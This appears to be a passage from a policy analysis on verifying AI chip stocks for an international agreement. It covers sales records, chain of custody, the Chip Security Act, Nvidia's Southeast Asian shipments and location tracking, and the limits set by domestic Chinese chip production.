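The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses sales records to check each party's register of chips. Its sponsors would also use power monitoring, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and challenge inspections (visits to sites that another party suspects). For new chips, the treaty relies on the small number of companies that make them.

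The sales records would have to go back several years, because many chips sold in 2023 still work. They would also have to cover small buyers, because the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility, and two ordinary H100 servers reach that limit. An inspector with records only from Nvidia and the largest server makers would lose track of many small purchases when distributors resold the servers.

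Scher and Thiergart's approach depends less on old paperwork. Inspectors would locate chips once, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then watch them with security cameras or on-chip mechanisms. This would create a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where each chip has been, so inspectors would not have to estimate the opening stock again every year.

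A chain of custody is much easier to start for new chips than for those already in use. At recent growth rates, chips sold during 2026 will make up more than half of all the computing power ever sold by the end of that year, so a register that covered only new chips from January would cover most of the stock by then. If an agreement froze production, though, the older chips would never become a small share of the total, and the inspector would still need the old sales records.

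Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses of computing power and showing that there are no undeclared ones. Comparing purchases with an audited inventory helps with part of the second task, which is showing that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. It provides no evidence about what the declared chips are doing, so an agreement that limited training as well as holdings would need other checks even if every chip were accounted for.

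### What the US Senate has asked Nvidia for

At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked Nvidia to account fully for the chips it had sold or shipped to Southeast Asia and for the revenue it had earned there. IANS reports that the request covers countries and companies, and that Huang agreed to it.

The wording is useful because it covers chips as well as money, and shipments as well as sales. If Nvidia answered with units by model, customer and delivery address, the committee would have something close to a ledger of deliveries to the region. It could then compare that ledger with import records, as Bloomberg did for Megaspeed.

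But Nvidia could read the request as covering only its own sales. Its answer would then leave out servers that American companies such as Aivres built with Nvidia chips and sold to firms in Malaysia. To include those, the committee would have to ask the server makers too.

Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, told House investigators he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or how much it had earned from them. Nvidia will therefore need to answer from its records. Scott has since ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its own records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro, so the committee may be able to compare Nvidia's new answer with whatever it gave the department in 2025.

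### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, could require regular checks on exported chips. It would require either location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent to other countries, on terms set by the Commerce Department, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July lawmakers were moving to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

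Scott first endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed to join the defence bill, and wrote on 4 December that the bill's text could appear within days. The Act was not yet law.

Its value to an inspector would depend on what the Commerce Department required. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. An inspection would produce an independent count, while a company's statement would only repeat the declaration the inspector wanted to test.

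The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia never put this in writing, but the association had more reason to exaggerate the difficulty than Nvidia had to exaggerate its abilities.

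The March version offers "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site as one option. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic visits need not be random or unannounced. The objection is sound because the 93 percent chance in the invented order depends on random selection and on the owner having no time to prepare. Rehman also criticizes giving the department up to a year after the law passes to impose the requirement.

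The Act would apply only to chips in foreign countries. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, so most of the world's stock would stay outside the system. China would be unlikely to accept an agreement that tracked exported chips closely without verifying the American stock.

### New licences and halted shipments

The Commerce Department's November rule has already created another source of records. It requires export licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). Qualifying purchases for US-headquartered companies need no licence, but Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter must report them.

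The licence applications and exporters' reports should together give the department a list of most lawful deliveries to the five countries. The licence requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so a Malaysian distributor that resold servers to another Malaysian company might have to apply. Regional revenue tables don't include this information. But the list would omit smuggled chips, and the US government might not share it with an international inspector. The department is also taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

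A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relays the report and says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship.

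The halt could easily create a false gap in a chip balance. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to a server maker, so some of the chips in the halted orders may already be in its sales figures. An analyst who assumed the usual delay would expect to find them in Southeast Asian data centers, even if they were still in a warehouse or had gone to a buyer elsewhere. The server makers' stock and delivery records would prevent this mistake.

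Nvidia is also collecting more evidence about where its chips are. It will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized sites (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia also plans physical checks after shipment, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

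The software covers more than 100,000 chips, while Nvidia had sold about 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and that researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait. The software also can't report on a chip that is still in its box, so it would not replace a physical inventory.

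### What better access could solve

Companies keep most of these records private to protect trade secrets. If Nvidia published its shipments by model and customer, competitors could combine them with revenue figures to work out its prices, and customers could see one another's discounts. A worldwide total for each model would reveal much less. Huang has already announced rounded totals for two generations of chips, so publishing regular figures a few months late would be a modest step.

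Serial numbers don't have to become public either. An independent body could receive the lists from sellers and buyers and report only the serial numbers without a match. In the invented order, the inspector would learn the serial numbers of 32 chips but no prices. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information, and recommend methods that protect confidentiality and cover only large-scale computing. Exempting small owners would protect more companies, but it would also exempt the small sites where hidden chips are hardest to find.

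**The vendor has an interest in the result**, so there is reason not to rely on its ledger alone. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, and a complete ledger might show that it had supplied a smuggler. Its first count of Megaspeed's chips was about 50,000 lower than the number later found in customs data. An inspector could check the ledger against the records of TSMC, which makes the silicon, and of the companies that supply the memory. If TSMC had delivered 2.1 million good dies for a chip that uses two, and Nvidia reported selling 1 million chips, Nvidia would have to account for the other 100,000 dies as scrap or stock. Nvidia could hide chips from this check only if its suppliers' records were also wrong.

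**Resale** is partly a problem of getting access to distributors' records, since distributors know who bought from them. But every resale adds another company, perhaps in a country that has not joined the agreement, and a company could refuse to open its books. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation, which would at least stop secrecy from being a safe way to cheat.

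**Classified purchases** are a harder case of the same problem. Suppose a defence ministry buys 20,000 chips through a contractor and won't identify the building that holds them. The vendor's ledger would include the chips, but no register open to inspectors would list them. The parties could agree on a way to count the chips without revealing their use, such as bringing them to a neutral room. If the parties exempted military chips, the agreement would not limit how many a state could hold, even if inspectors could see every commercial record.

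### What would remain with every record open

Records can show who last admitted having a chip, but not where it went next. In the invented order, the records for the 32 missing chips end at the cloud company. If it sold them to someone who kept no records, the inspector could prove that they were missing and hold the company responsible, but would need other means to find them. If the chips turned up later, their serial numbers would link them to the original order.

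A complete record can also name the wrong customer. TSMC's records may have done so when the company made dies for Sophgo that allegedly ended up with Huawei. Matching serial numbers would not reveal this unless inspectors also visited the named customer.

The most serious limit is domestic production. All the comparisons above work because the seller and the buyer are separate and at least one of them is outside the control of the state being checked. If a state controls the chip designer, the factory, the data center and the auditor, it can leave the same chips off every list, and the serial numbers would still match and the balance would still be zero.

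This already matters for China, where outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by at least 380,000 H100e. Even perfect records from Nvidia, AMD and TSMC could not narrow that range for chips made entirely in China. China has a similar reason to doubt American records, but most of Nvidia's silicon comes from Taiwan, so an inspector could ask a supplier outside the United States. That check would weaken if production moved to American factories.

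Inspectors inside the factories could count production themselves instead of relying on the state's accounts. They would record how many wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, entered production and how many working chips came out. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring fabrication plants for this reason. Monitoring would cover future production at known plants, but not chips made before the inspectors arrived or at a plant the state had kept secret.

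Foreign suppliers' records could help an inspector estimate the most chips that a Chinese plant could make. Chinese plants use equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and those companies know which machines they have sold. The MATCH Act, another of the three measures headed for the defence bill, would require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Their applications could show which machines were still running. The inspector would still have to find out how much of the plant's capacity went to AI chips and how many of those chips worked.
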